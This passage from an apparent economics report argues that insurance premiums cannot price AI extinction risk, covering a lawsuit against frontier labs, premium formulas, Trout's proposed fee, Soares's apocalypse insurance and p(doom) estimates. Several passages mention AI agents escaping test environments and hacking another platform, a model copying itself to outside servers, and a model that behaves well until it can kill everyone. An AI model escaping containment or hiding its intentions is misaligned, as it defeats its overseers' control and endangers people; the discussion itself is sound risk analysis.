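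This case is stronger than the collider cases in some ways. CERN's physicists denied any danger, whereas the nonprofits can quote the defendants. They cite the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", although that covers more than extinction. They also describe harm that has already happened, including an incident in July when AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform. All the defendants also do business in the United States.

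Even so, California's law requires private plaintiffs to show that they have themselves lost money or property. Johnson thought that an injunction against the collider would have been easy to get if it had broken a binding safety standard. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits argue that developing superintelligence is itself unlawful, but they have no such standard to cite. A hacking incident is also weak evidence for a particular probability of extinction. Even if the nonprofits won, the order would not bind companies in China.

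As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had filed a response. No further step had been reported by early December. Two months before the suit, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had reported that lawyers doubted whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

An injunction could prevent extinction without putting a price on it. Lawsuits seeking one might raise premiums slightly, since some liability policies cover the cost of defending suits that seek a court order instead of damages, and an insurer that expected more of these suits would charge more. But the premium would then depend on how likely a company was to be sued. Since the plaintiffs rely heavily on what executives have said, a company might lower its premium just by talking less about extinction.

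## What a premium for extinction cover would measure

The simple premium formula can show what a premium for extinction cover would depend on once it allows for claims that nobody can make and payers that run out of money.

### The formula with unpayable outcomes

List everything the year could bring, such as no accident, a small accident, a large accident or extinction. For each outcome, calculate

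p × c × (the smallest of L, K and A)

Then add up the results and add the margin, M, to get the premium. The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the probability of the outcome.
- c is 1 if somebody could make a claim and enforce it, and 0 if nobody could.
- L is the loss.
- K is the policy limit.
- A is the money that the insurer would have available to pay.
- M is the margin for costs, capital and profit.

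After an ordinary house fire, c is 1 and the insurer has plenty of money, so the formula gives the same premium as before. After extinction, c is 0, so extinction adds nothing to the premium, no matter how likely it is or how large the loss. Total civilizational collapse also adds nothing.

Economists who study failing insurers use a similar formula. Biffis and Millossovich (2012), in *Optimal insurance with counterparty default risk*, assume that the policyholder receives either the promised sum or whatever the insurer has left, if that is less. In their model, the lowest premium an insurer will accept is

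expected promised payments + required return on capital − expected shortfall

The shortfall is the part of its promises that the insurer fails to pay. It comes off the premium because a promise the insurer never has to keep costs it nothing. Biffis and Millossovich had earthquakes and financial crises in mind, and their insurer defaults only when it runs out of assets. But the same subtraction applies to extinction cover, where the shortfall is the whole promise because nobody would be alive to enforce it.

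Buyers also have reason to care how much an insurer can pay. *Optimal Reinsurance under Endogenous Default and Background Risk* (2025) works out how much cover an insurer should buy from a reinsurer that might fail. Even if the reinsurer adds no margin to the fair premium, the best policy has a limit equal to the reinsurer's reserve, since cover above that limit would never pay out. No reserve is useful to a policyholder after extinction, so by the same reasoning the best limit for extinction cover is zero.

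### A premium that falls as the danger grows

Suppose an AI developer buys liability insurance with a limit of $10 billion. That limit is high but perhaps possible. Trout found in 2025 that the largest single property and liability policies seem to be in the low billions, and that a company with several policies might have up to $20 billion in total cover.

If humanity survives the year, there is a 1% chance of an accident that uses up the whole $10 billion. With no risk of extinction, the fair premium is $100 million.

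Now add a 10% chance that the developer's research causes extinction before the insurer pays any claim. The insurer can have to pay only in the other 90% of cases, so

fair premium = 90% × 1% × $10 billion = $90 million

The world has become far more dangerous, and the premium has dropped by $10 million. The fair premium would be $50 million if the chance of extinction were 50%, and $1 million if it were 99%.

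A 10% chance of extinction makes the arithmetic easy to see. With a 0.1% chance, the fair premium would be $99.9 million, and the $100,000 reduction would be much smaller than the insurer's uncertainty about ordinary accidents. In practice, nobody would notice the reduction, so nobody could detect the danger from the premium.

Suppose the policy expressly promises to pay $10 billion if the developer causes extinction. The expected promised payments are now $1.09 billion, with $1 billion for extinction and $90 million for accidents. But the expected shortfall is $1 billion, so the fair premium is still $90 million. An insurer that forgot to subtract the shortfall would charge about 12 times the fair premium.

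A clause excluding extinction would not save the insurer anything either, so the fair premium for the developer's policy is $90 million with or without one. Other exclusions do save money. If a power grid fails, for example, millions of people could have claims, so an insurer that excludes such failures can charge less. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from the failure of critical infrastructure, warlike acts and nuclear harm.

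The developer would get no discount for reducing only the risk of extinction. Suppose a safeguard cuts that risk from 10% to 5% and has no effect on ordinary accidents. The fair premium rises from $90 million to $95 million, because people are more likely to be alive to make a claim. So the developer would pay for the safeguard and another $5 million for insurance.

### What competition would do to the price

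An insurer could charge $1,000 a year for a policy that promises $1 million if humanity goes extinct and covers nothing else. Since the insurer would never pay a claim, almost all of the $1,000 would be profit. A rival could charge $500 and still make a large profit, and another could charge $50. Competition would push the price down to the cost of selling the policy, which might be $5 if customers bought it online.

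The price would be $5 whether the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in ten, and whether the policy promised $1 million or $1 trillion. The AI researcher Nate Soares has reported that insurers would sell such cover cheaply.

Actuarial principles lead to a similar conclusion. Under the Casualty Actuarial Society's statement, a rate is reasonable and not excessive if it is a sound estimate of all the expected future costs of taking on the risk. For pure extinction cover, the only such cost is paperwork, so a premium of $1,000 would be excessive.

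A law requiring AI developers to carry $1 trillion of extinction cover would therefore achieve very little. Insurers could sell the cover for the cost of issuing the certificates. A large developer might not need an outside insurer at all. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) points out that companies such as Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through subsidiaries called captives. A captive could promise to pay its parent company $1 trillion after extinction without setting aside any money.

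Setting money aside would not change the price much. Trout and colleagues describe catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put money into a trust and earn more interest than other bonds pay. If a specified disaster happens, the buyers lose some or all of their money, which goes toward paying claims. Since the money is already in the trust, policyholders need not worry that the payer will go bankrupt. Some have suggested that the interest on such bonds could reveal what investors think about extreme AI risks. Trout and colleagues doubt that this would work well, because the bonds are complex and AI companies know much more about the risks than investors do.

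Investors would have no reason to demand extra interest on a bond that covered only extinction, even if they thought extinction was likely, because the owner of an ordinary bond would also get nothing back if humanity went extinct.

### The price of a dollar in each outcome

Economists call the amount people pay now for a dollar they will receive only if a particular event happens a state-contingent price. The homeowners who pay $2,600 to insure a $200,000 house are buying 200,000 of these dollars, payable only if the house burns down, at 1.3 cents each.

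Each of those dollars has a 1% chance of arriving, so its expected value is 1 cent. The homeowners are willing to pay more because they will need money much more after a fire than they do now. Market prices in general reflect both what people expect and how they feel about risk, as the IFRS Foundation, which publishes international accounting standards, explains in its standard for insurance contracts. A state-contingent price therefore depends on two things:

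price now = probability of the event × value of a dollar after the event

The value is relative to a dollar today. To keep the AI developer's example simple, suppose a dollar is worth as much after an accident as it is now, and nobody minds waiting a year for money. These assumptions give the following prices.

| Outcome this year | Probability | Price now of $1 in that outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives with no accident | 89.1% | 89.1 cents |
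| Humanity survives and the accident happens | 0.9% | 0.9 cents |
| Extinction | 10% | 0 cents |

The developer's policy pays $10 billion if the accident happens. At 0.9 cents per dollar of cover, the fair premium is $90 million, as before. The policy can also include $10 billion payable after extinction at no extra charge.

A dollar would be worth nothing after extinction because money is useful only if somebody will accept it in exchange for something. People who buy life insurance also expect to be dead when it pays out, but they care about relatives who will spend the money, and extinction would leave no relatives. The payout couldn't fund a monument to humanity either, because nobody would be left to build it. The buyer could try to resell the policy before extinction, but the payout would be just as worthless to every later owner.

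The premium for extinction cover could be zero even if people would pay enormous sums to prevent extinction, because a premium is the price of money received after a disaster. If a value per statistical life of $10 million is right, a person would pay about $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year, but nothing for $1 million that arrived after everybody was dead.

Premiums for lesser disasters are often higher than the expected claims because people need money more after a loss. A dollar is worth more to someone who has lost a house, and probably more still to someone who has also lost a job. But as the damage approaches total collapse, there is less and less to buy, and eventually nobody accepts dollars. The value of a dollar could therefore rise as disasters get worse, then fall to nothing in the worst ones.

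The insurer collects $90 million now and pays claims later. If humanity survives the year, its expected claims are $100 million, so it needs to earn about 11% on the premium to cover them. Lenders would demand roughly that much interest if they also believed there was a 10% chance that they would die before being repaid. If lenders ignored the danger and interest rates were zero, the insurer would have to charge $100 million. The danger still would not raise the premium, because the insurer would charge the same amount if there were no risk of extinction.

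### Charges for ambiguity and reputation

Insurers often charge more when they don't know how likely a loss is, and nobody knows how likely extinction is. An insurer might therefore add a large amount to the premium for this uncertainty, and the premium might then reflect the danger.

Professional standards allow for such charges. The Casualty Actuarial Society includes a charge for the risk that costs will differ from what the actuary expects. The IFRS Foundation bases its risk adjustment on how much extra an insurer would want for taking on uncertain payments instead of fixed ones. For example, an insurer with equal chances of paying 90 or 110 would usually prefer to pay 100 for certain, and the adjustment is the amount that would make it indifferent between the two. The adjustment is larger when losses are rare and severe, and when the insurer knows less.

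But the adjustment is for uncertainty about what the insurer will have to pay. The IFRS standard requires insurers to consider the full range of outcomes, including catastrophes, and assign each a probability and a set of payments. Extinction would go into the calculation with payments of zero. Even if experts disagreed about its probability by a factor of a million, the insurer would still know that it would pay nothing if extinction happened.

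Ambiguity about extinction can affect the premium for a policy that also covers ordinary accidents. Suppose the developer's insurer thinks the chance of extinction is between 1% and 20%. Its expected claims are then $99 million at 1% and $80 million at 20%. A cautious insurer would plan for the higher figure, which means assuming the lower chance of extinction. However unsure the insurer was, caution would never raise the fair premium above $100 million, the fair premium if extinction were impossible.

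Ambiguity about ordinary accidents, by contrast, can raise a premium. If a new AI model has somewhere between a 1% and 3% chance of causing a $10 billion accident, an insurer might charge close to $300 million. People could easily mistake this for a charge for extinction, especially if the model also posed that risk. Now suppose careful tests show that the chance of an accident is only 1%, but that the chance of extinction is 20%. The fair premium falls to $80 million, even though the news is terrible.

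Nuclear power shows that insurers can price a poorly understood risk. According to Trout's 2026 article, by the 1970s nuclear insurers had estimated, from very little data, that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of operating a reactor. This was roughly right, whereas the latest government report gave a figure of once in 20,000 years. The insurers had good reason to be careful because they would have to pay if they were wrong. An insurer that underestimated the risk of extinction would never have to pay, so it would not have the same reason to be careful.

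An insurer might also charge for damage to its reputation. If it expected to lose $20 million of other business by insuring a company that the public considered reckless, it would add $20 million to that company's premium. The insurer would bear this cost while people were still alive. If the public were well informed, the charge might even rise with the risk of extinction.

However, the charge would measure public disapproval, which might have little to do with the danger. A specialist insurer that sold nothing to households would have less business to lose, so it could charge less for the same policy. Some insurance executives might reasonably refuse to deal with a dangerous developer at any price because they did not want to die, but less worried competitors could still sell the policy.

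### Lesser accidents with the same cause

A better objection is that the same failures could cause both ordinary accidents and extinction. Trout describes an AI model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Victims could sue, so an insurer would want to prevent those crimes. Stopping models from escaping might also make extinction less likely. Trout argues that if lesser catastrophes are correlated with existential ones, efforts to reduce the lesser ones should help with both.

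Insurers can encourage such efforts through their premiums. Trout and colleagues propose that premiums for AI systems should start from severity × probability × usage. Testers would estimate severity by attacking a system to see how badly it failed (red teaming), and probability by measuring how often it failed under normal conditions. Usage would come from AI companies' records of how much each customer used the system. Insurers would then give discounts for good safeguards. Nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% to customers with excellent security.

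A 40% discount on the developer's $90 million premium would be $36 million, which could pay for a lot of safety work. But the insurer would base the discount on accidents that could lead to claims. For example, the developer could install three safeguards.

| Safeguard | Chance of accident if humanity survives | Chance of extinction | Fair premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | $90 million |
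| Halves accidents only | 0.5% | 10% | $45 million |
| Halves accidents and extinction | 0.5% | 5% | $47.5 million |
| Halves extinction only | 1% | 5% | $95 million |

The safeguard that halves both risks saves the developer $42.5 million, so insurance would encourage the developer to install it. But the safeguard that leaves the risk of extinction unchanged saves $45 million. If both cost the same, a developer that looked only at its insurance bill would choose the worse one. The difference in savings is so small that anyone who cared at all about extinction would ignore it. The incentive problem would matter more if the better safeguard cost, say, $30 million extra, because lower premiums would not cover any of that extra cost.

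Insurance can reduce the risk of extinction as a side effect, when the cheapest way to prevent the harm insurers would pay for also prevents extinction. There is little evidence about how often this happens. A defence against escaping models seems likely to help prevent both, but a defence against a model that behaves perfectly until it can kill everyone would help prevent only extinction, because such a model would cause no earlier accidents for an insurer to notice.

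Trout adds in his 2026 article that even if insurers cannot tell which developers are careful, they can charge more to those that are larger or that use AI more widely. These premiums would discourage risky activity in general, which could reduce the risk of extinction. The effect would probably be weak for the largest companies. Alphabet and Microsoft each have annual revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Trout's 2025 article, so a premium of $90 million would be less than 0.1% of either company's revenue. Insurers might have more influence if the law required developers to have insurance and insurers refused to cover those that did not meet a safety standard.

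Weil has proposed extra damages for near misses, which would give insurers a stronger reason to care about accidents that could have become catastrophes. Without a measure like this, the premium reflects only the harm accidents actually do.

### When a regulator sets the charge

A government could require developers to pay more when their work carries a greater risk of extinction. Trout set out a detailed scheme of this sort in 2024. Developers that train AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to pay the government a fee for each training run. In return, the government would insure them against disasters that private insurers could not cover.

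A government agency would decide how bad each kind of disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts would estimate the probabilities. The experts would include developers, who may know the most about their own models but would also like a lower fee. Trout suggests leaving out a developer's answer when the agency calculates that developer's fee.

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An expert earns more for an answer that is more common than the group predicted. If most experts are honest, each one can expect to earn the most by being honest too. The method suits questions about extinction because the organisers can pay the experts without waiting to see whether the disaster happens. But it rewards honesty, and honest experts can all be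 wrong in the same direction. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Unlike an insurance premium, this fee would rise with the chance of extinction. If the agency valued eight billion lives at $10 million each, the harm would come to $80 quadrillion. The fee for a training run with a one in a million chance of causing extinction would then be $80 billion. If the experts thought the chance was one in 100 million, the fee would be $800 million. Probably no survey could reliably distinguish between those two probabilities.

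The agency would also have to decide whether to count the people who would never be born. Counting them could make the fee many times larger.

In 2024 Trout called the scheme insurance, but noted that it could also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. He was more definite in 2025, writing that for "literally existential risks" the point of the scheme is "not insurance per se" and that the premiums are effectively a Pigouvian tax.

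The OECD, whose definitions governments use to compare their revenues, defines taxes as compulsory, "unrequited" payments to government, meaning that the benefits people receive are not normally in proportion to what they pay. Suppose a developer's fee consists of $50 million for disasters that people would survive and $800 million for extinction. In return for the $50 million, the government would compensate the victims of those disasters. The $800 million buys no protection, so that part of the fee is a tax.

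The premium might still be a good tax. If a safeguard halved the risk of extinction and the experts recognised this, the developer would save $400 million, whereas a private insurer would give no discount. The agency could also spend the money on safety research, as Trout recommends. But the saving would depend on a value officials had chosen and a probability experts had guessed. A fire insurer that charges too little loses money when more houses burn than it expected, and has to raise its premiums or go out of business. An agency that set the extinction tax too low would suffer no such losses while humanity survived, so it could keep undercharging.

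## Paying people in advance for the risk

In 2023 Nate Soares proposed that AI companies should have to buy "apocalypse insurance", at a price that rose with the danger of their work. He was writing partly for libertarians, who dislike bans but mostly agree that a factory owner whose lead dust poisons the neighbours should pay for the harm. Compulsory liability insurance applies the same rule to people who could do more damage than they could pay for. Without it, Soares argued, they keep the gains from a large risk and leave others with the losses, which he considered a form of theft.

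When Soares suggested insurance for AI risk, people regularly objected that an insurer would sell the cover very cheaply, since the catastrophe would destroy the insurer before it had to pay. Soares accepted the point and changed the contract so that the AI company must pay in advance, to everyone it puts at risk.

Soares compared this to aircraft. A plane could crash on people who never gave it permission to fly over them, but society could in principle bill the airline for the risk. Suppose a resident has a one in 100 million chance of dying this way in a year. At $10 million per life, the airline would owe that resident 10 cents, and it could reduce the bill by flying safer planes. He thinks an AI developer is taking a much larger risk with everyone's life, so it would owe far more, and it would have to stop if it could not pay.

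Soares did not know how to assess the risk, though he mentioned large real-money prediction markets. He left open whether future people should count and how anyone could send a bill on their behalf. He thought companies might pay partly with a share of what their technology earned, but saw difficulties with that too. He doubted that the world could run such a scheme, and instead advocates an international shutdown of AI development enforced by governments.

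### Why this is not insurance

A miner who gets an extra $1,000 for a dangerous shift keeps it whether or not the tunnel collapses. The money pays him for taking the risk, and his family still needs life insurance. Similarly, under Soares's scheme, the company that creates the danger pays the people who bear it. The payment is the same whether or not the disaster happens, and nobody pools risks or files claims.

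The argument against extinction cover does not apply to advance payments, because developers would make them while people, courts and banks still exist. Like Trout's proposed fee, these payments would reward a developer for reducing the risk of extinction, but the money would go to the people at risk instead of a government.

An advance payment cannot protect anyone from the disaster. Recipients can enjoy the money until then, and they owe nothing back if the world survives, unlike someone who takes money up front in a bet on the end of the world. If extinction comes, they are no better off than if they had never been paid.

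### How much each person would be owed

The usual starting point is the value per statistical life, which economists often estimate from wages. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for jobs that carry an extra one in 10,000 chance of death. On average, one of them dies and the group receives $10 million, though no worker agreed to die for that amount.

At the usual American value of $10 million per statistical life, a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion for eight billion people. The world produces roughly $120 trillion a year. The US Department of Transportation currently uses a higher value, $14.2 million, which would raise the total to more than $1,100 trillion.

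These sums are too high for the world as a whole, because poorer people accept less money for the same risk. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, puts the income elasticity of the value per statistical life at about 0.5 to 1, meaning that the value rises by 5% to 10% when income rises by 10%. Average income worldwide is roughly a sixth of the American average, so the corresponding value is between about $1.7 million and $4.1 million, and the bill for a 1% risk falls to between about $136 trillion and $328 trillion. That is still more than the world produces in a year. Adjusting for income would also mean paying a Malawian farmer much less than an American lawyer for the same chance of death. This follows from treating the payment as a trade, but many people would consider it unjust.

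The method stops working for large risks. Simple multiplication implies that people would accept certain death for $10 million, but almost nobody would. Money is useful to people only if they live to spend it, and each extra dollar benefits them less than the one before.

A formula in Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, makes it possible to see how quickly the price rises. The economist Martin Weitzman imagined someone who weighs consumption against a chance of death. With the rough values he suggests (a life worth 100 times yearly consumption, and a standard level of risk aversion), well-being comes to

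101 − 1/C

where C is consumption and today's level is 1. Death scores 0, today's life scores 100, and even unlimited wealth cannot score more than 101. A payment A makes up for a chance of death q if

(1 − q) × (101 − 1/(1 + A)) = 100

| Extra chance of death | Payment by simple multiplication | Payment under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 years of consumption | 0.11 years |
| 0.5% | 0.5 years | 1 year |
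| 0.9% | 0.9 years | 9.9 years |
| 1% | 1 year | No sum is enough |

The cut-off at 1% depends on the formula's assumption that people spend the whole payment in the period when they face the risk, whereas most would spread it over many years. But the formula suggests that $100,000 could be far too little for a 1% risk, even for people who would gladly take $1,000 for a 0.01% risk.

When the judge Richard Posner considered the chance that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet, he valued each life at only $50,000, because he thought people care proportionately less about such tiny probabilities. Johnson objects that a life is worth no less when the threat to it is unlikely, and uses a standard $5 million instead. For the six billion people he assumes, that raises the loss from $300 trillion to $30,000 trillion.

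### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman used the formula as part of a larger argument about climate change. He wanted to know how much we should give up now to have one more unit of consumption in a future that might be catastrophic. In his model the answer is

β × ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

Here y is the growth of consumption between now and the future, measured as a logarithm, and f(y) is the probability density of each outcome. The symbol η is risk aversion, and β reduces the value of things that come later.

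Suppose growth follows a bell curve, but we have to estimate its width from a limited record. The true width might be greater than our estimate, so extreme outcomes are more likely than the estimated curve implies. Allowing for this gives the curve a "fat tail", in which the probability of very bad outcomes falls slowly as the outcomes get worse. But an extra dollar quickly becomes more valuable as people get poorer. If risk aversion is 2, each tenfold fall in consumption makes a dollar 100 times as valuable. Far enough into the tail, this value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of an extra future dollar is infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that we should sacrifice nearly everything to protect the future.

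Weitzman did not take the infinite result literally. He made it finite by putting a floor under consumption, based on something like "the value of statistical civilization as we know it". If civilization is worth 1,000 times yearly consumption per person, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended all life. If it is worth only 100 times, the same formula gives 33%. Weitzman thought this value could be estimated to within a factor of about ten at best, so the formula cannot be used to choose between the two answers.

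William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied that the theorem needs very special assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines a killer asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, we should pay even if the asteroid's chance of hitting us is one in 10 to the power of 1,000,000. No society would do that, so he concludes that near-zero consumption must be extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also finds that past collapses in consumption do not have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. This finding is weaker for extinction, because the historical record contains only disasters that somebody survived.

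*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) compares two probability curves that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming. Under the thin-tailed curve, an extra unit of consumption is worth on average 13 times what it is worth without warming, while under the fat-tailed curve its value is infinite. Pindyck proposes capping the value, perhaps at some multiple of the value of a life, which removes the infinity.

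Weitzman had anticipated this. A cap replaces infinity with a very large number, but that number depends on where the economist puts the cap. The philosopher Dethier thinks that Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities policymakers should consider. For extinction, the replies argue convincingly against an infinite figure, since people plainly do not give up everything to avoid tiny risks, but they do not supply a reliable finite one.

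Economists often describe prevention as insurance, which can cause confusion. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) suggests that the main purpose of limiting greenhouse gases is effectively to "buy insurance against catastrophic global warming". But this "insurance" reduces the danger, as a sprinkler system does, and has no insurer to pay claims afterward.

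### Jones on how much to spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the value of life to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response. If people will pay that much to avoid a 0.3% risk, they might pay a great deal to avoid a larger one.

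His baseline model makes these assumptions:

- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, at the end of a ten-year period.
- Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would eliminate half of that half.
- A life is worth $10 million, about 180 times an average American's yearly consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including a risk from 0% to 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

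Jones's baseline result is hard to reconcile with its own assumptions. Spending a full year's GDP would cost about $85,000 per American and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. Even the first dollars, which reduce the risk most, would return only about 40 cents each. The discrepancy seems to come from the model's units, since Jones sets both one year's consumption and the income of the whole ten-year period equal to 1. With matching units, his baseline would justify no spending. If the risk were 10%, however, some spending would be justified, because the first dollars would return about $4 each.

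Jones's more modest recommendation is easier to defend. He thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, or more than $310 billion (Gilson 2026). Spending $3.1 trillion over ten years would be worth the money to Americans alone if it cut their risk of death by about a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody knows whether it would, and Lashkari asks what the investment would consist of, since many proposals for making AI safer would also slow its development.

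Jones and Soares price different things. Jones asks how much we should spend to reduce the risk, so his answer is zero if nothing can reduce it. Soares asks how much a company owes people for exposing them to the risk. If only stopping can reduce the risk, the company owes the full amount until it stops.

### Which probability to use

The bill is proportional to the chance of extinction, and estimates of that chance differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) put the chance that AI would cause extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100 at 0.38%. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers about "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

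Recent estimates from individual researchers are higher. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who gave no date. Klainerman also cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

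Multiplying each estimate by eight billion lives gives these bills. The last column uses the lower worldwide value of a life.

| Estimate | Chance | At $10 million a life | At $1.7 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 0.38% | $304 trillion | $52 trillion |
| Median AI researcher | 5% | $4,000 trillion | $680 trillion |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Over $8,000 trillion | Over $1,360 trillion |
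| Irving | About 50% | $40,000 trillion | $6,800 trillion |
| Williams | 70% | $56,000 trillion | $9,520 trillion |

The figures are not strictly comparable, since they cover different periods and the researchers' 5% includes outcomes that people would survive. In every row but the first, the risk is also so large that simple multiplication probably understates the payment people would want. The cost also depends on the period. The same superforecasters gave only a one in a million chance of extinction by 2030, and compensating people for that risk at $10 million a life would cost $80 billion, which a few very large companies could pay.

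Asking more forecasters might not settle the matter. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than human experts gave. But the models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters think AI is more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050. That forecast includes disasters far short of extinction, so it does not belong in this calculation.

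Harford and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, doubt that such numbers mean much, and Shendruk points out that no data support them. They are right that a figure like 10% can make a guess sound like a measurement. A company whose payments depended on such a figure would also have an incentive to hire experts who gave lower ones. But a lack of data does not make the chance zero, and a regulator that charged nothing would in effect be assuming that it was.

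Even if everyone agreed on the total, it would still have to be divided among the developers. If five developers are racing, each can claim that the others would create the same danger without it. Charging each developer only for the risk it adds could leave most of the total unpaid, while charging each for the whole risk would collect the total five times.

### People who do not exist yet

Paying in advance does not help the people whom extinction would prevent from being born, since they could never collect the money. Whether their absence counts as a loss is disputed, but including them can outweigh everything else in the calculation. When Jones counts future people equal in number to those now alive, and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, his baseline spending rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. Johnson values one year of life at $129,000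 and multiplies that by six billion people and by the number of years the Earth has left, so each of those years adds $774 trillion to the total.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that this kind of reasoning would justify preventing catastrophe even if people now alive had to make extreme sacrifices. They think democratic governments cannot base policy on it and do not need to, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the present generation, already supports spending much more on prevention than governments do now. Soares's bill does not depend on future people either, since it is unaffordable at most current estimates even without counting them.

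### People who would refuse any sum

Soares describes the payment as a trade, which requires both sides to agree. Some of the world's eight billion people would refuse at any price. A billionaire can already afford nearly anything for sale, and many parents would not accept money for a risk to their children. If every person had to consent, one refusal would stop a developer.

A government could instead set a price and let the developer proceed once it had paid, much as governments compensate owners when they take land for a road. Nobody would then have a veto, but the payment would no longer be a trade, because people might not prefer the money to being safe.

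Humanity as a whole cannot be compensated out of wealth it already has. A worker who gets $100,000 for a dangerous job can buy a better car, but if eight billion people get $100,000 each, the world has no more cars than before, so prices rise. The payments would total $800 trillion, and everything the developer's shareholders own would cover only a small fraction of that. Any real compensation would have to come from what AI produces later.

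### A share of future gains

A developer might therefore offer people a share of its future profits. People could have reason to accept, since advanced AI could make them much richer or cure diseases that would otherwise kill them. A patient may likewise sensibly accept a risky operation for the chance of a longer life.

How much risk such gains could justify depends on what they are. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, a planner acting for everyone should accept an immediate, one-off risk of extinction only if it were below 0.28%. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises earlier work in which Jones found that explosive growth is worth the risk only if people keep gaining a lot from extra wealth, or if they expect to live much longer. People who are already comfortable could gain far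 more from another 50 healthy years than from becoming ten times richer.

A promise of future gains is also easy to inflate. A developer that had planned to keep 10% of all the wealth superintelligence created could announce that it would keep only 9%, and claim to have paid humanity an immense sum. It would have done so without paying anyone anything or reducing the danger. Soares questions whether that wealth is the developer's to give away.

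Tradable shares would be better, because people could sell them immediately, but the shares would be worth less as the risk rose. Ignoring interest, a share that pays each person $200,000 if humanity survives is worth $198,000 if the chance of extinction is 1%, and $100,000 if the chance is 50%. Unless developers had to issue more shares as the danger grew, the most reckless developer would pay people the least.

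Cash does not have this flaw, and for small risks a cash payment could work roughly as Soares intended. For risks as large as many AI researchers now estimate, no company could afford the payments, and some people would refuse any amount. A government can still put a money value on the lives at stake when it decides how much to spend on prevention, as it does for road safety. A homeowner can buy both sprinklers to protect the house and insurance to replace it if it burns, but with extinction, people can pay only for prevention.

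## Bets, loans and interest rates as signals of extinction risk

Soares thought large betting markets might help supply the probability his scheme needs. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If traders will pay 30 cents for a share in a candidate's victory, they think the candidate has roughly a 30% chance of winning.

Nobody could spend the winnings from a share that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct by 2030. So even if extinction were 90% likely, the only reason to buy the share would be to resell it. But anyone who sold one for 10 cents could keep the money for as long as humanity survived.

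Sellers may not push the price to zero, because prediction markets usually make them set aside enough money to pay the winners. If that money earns no interest for four years and could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, selling is worthwhile only above about 18 cents. A few people buying for fun could therefore hold the price at 10 cents, which would look like a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction even though none of the traders believed it.

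### Paying the pessimist first

A bet on extinction makes more sense if the optimist pays first and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, described such an "apocalypse bet". Suppose the pessimist expects the apocalypse in 2020 and the optimist expects it in 2030. The optimist pays the pessimist an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020. If the world is still there in 2020, the pessimist pays the optimist two ounces a year until 2030. Yudkowsky hoped that a market in these contracts would reveal when people expected the world to end.

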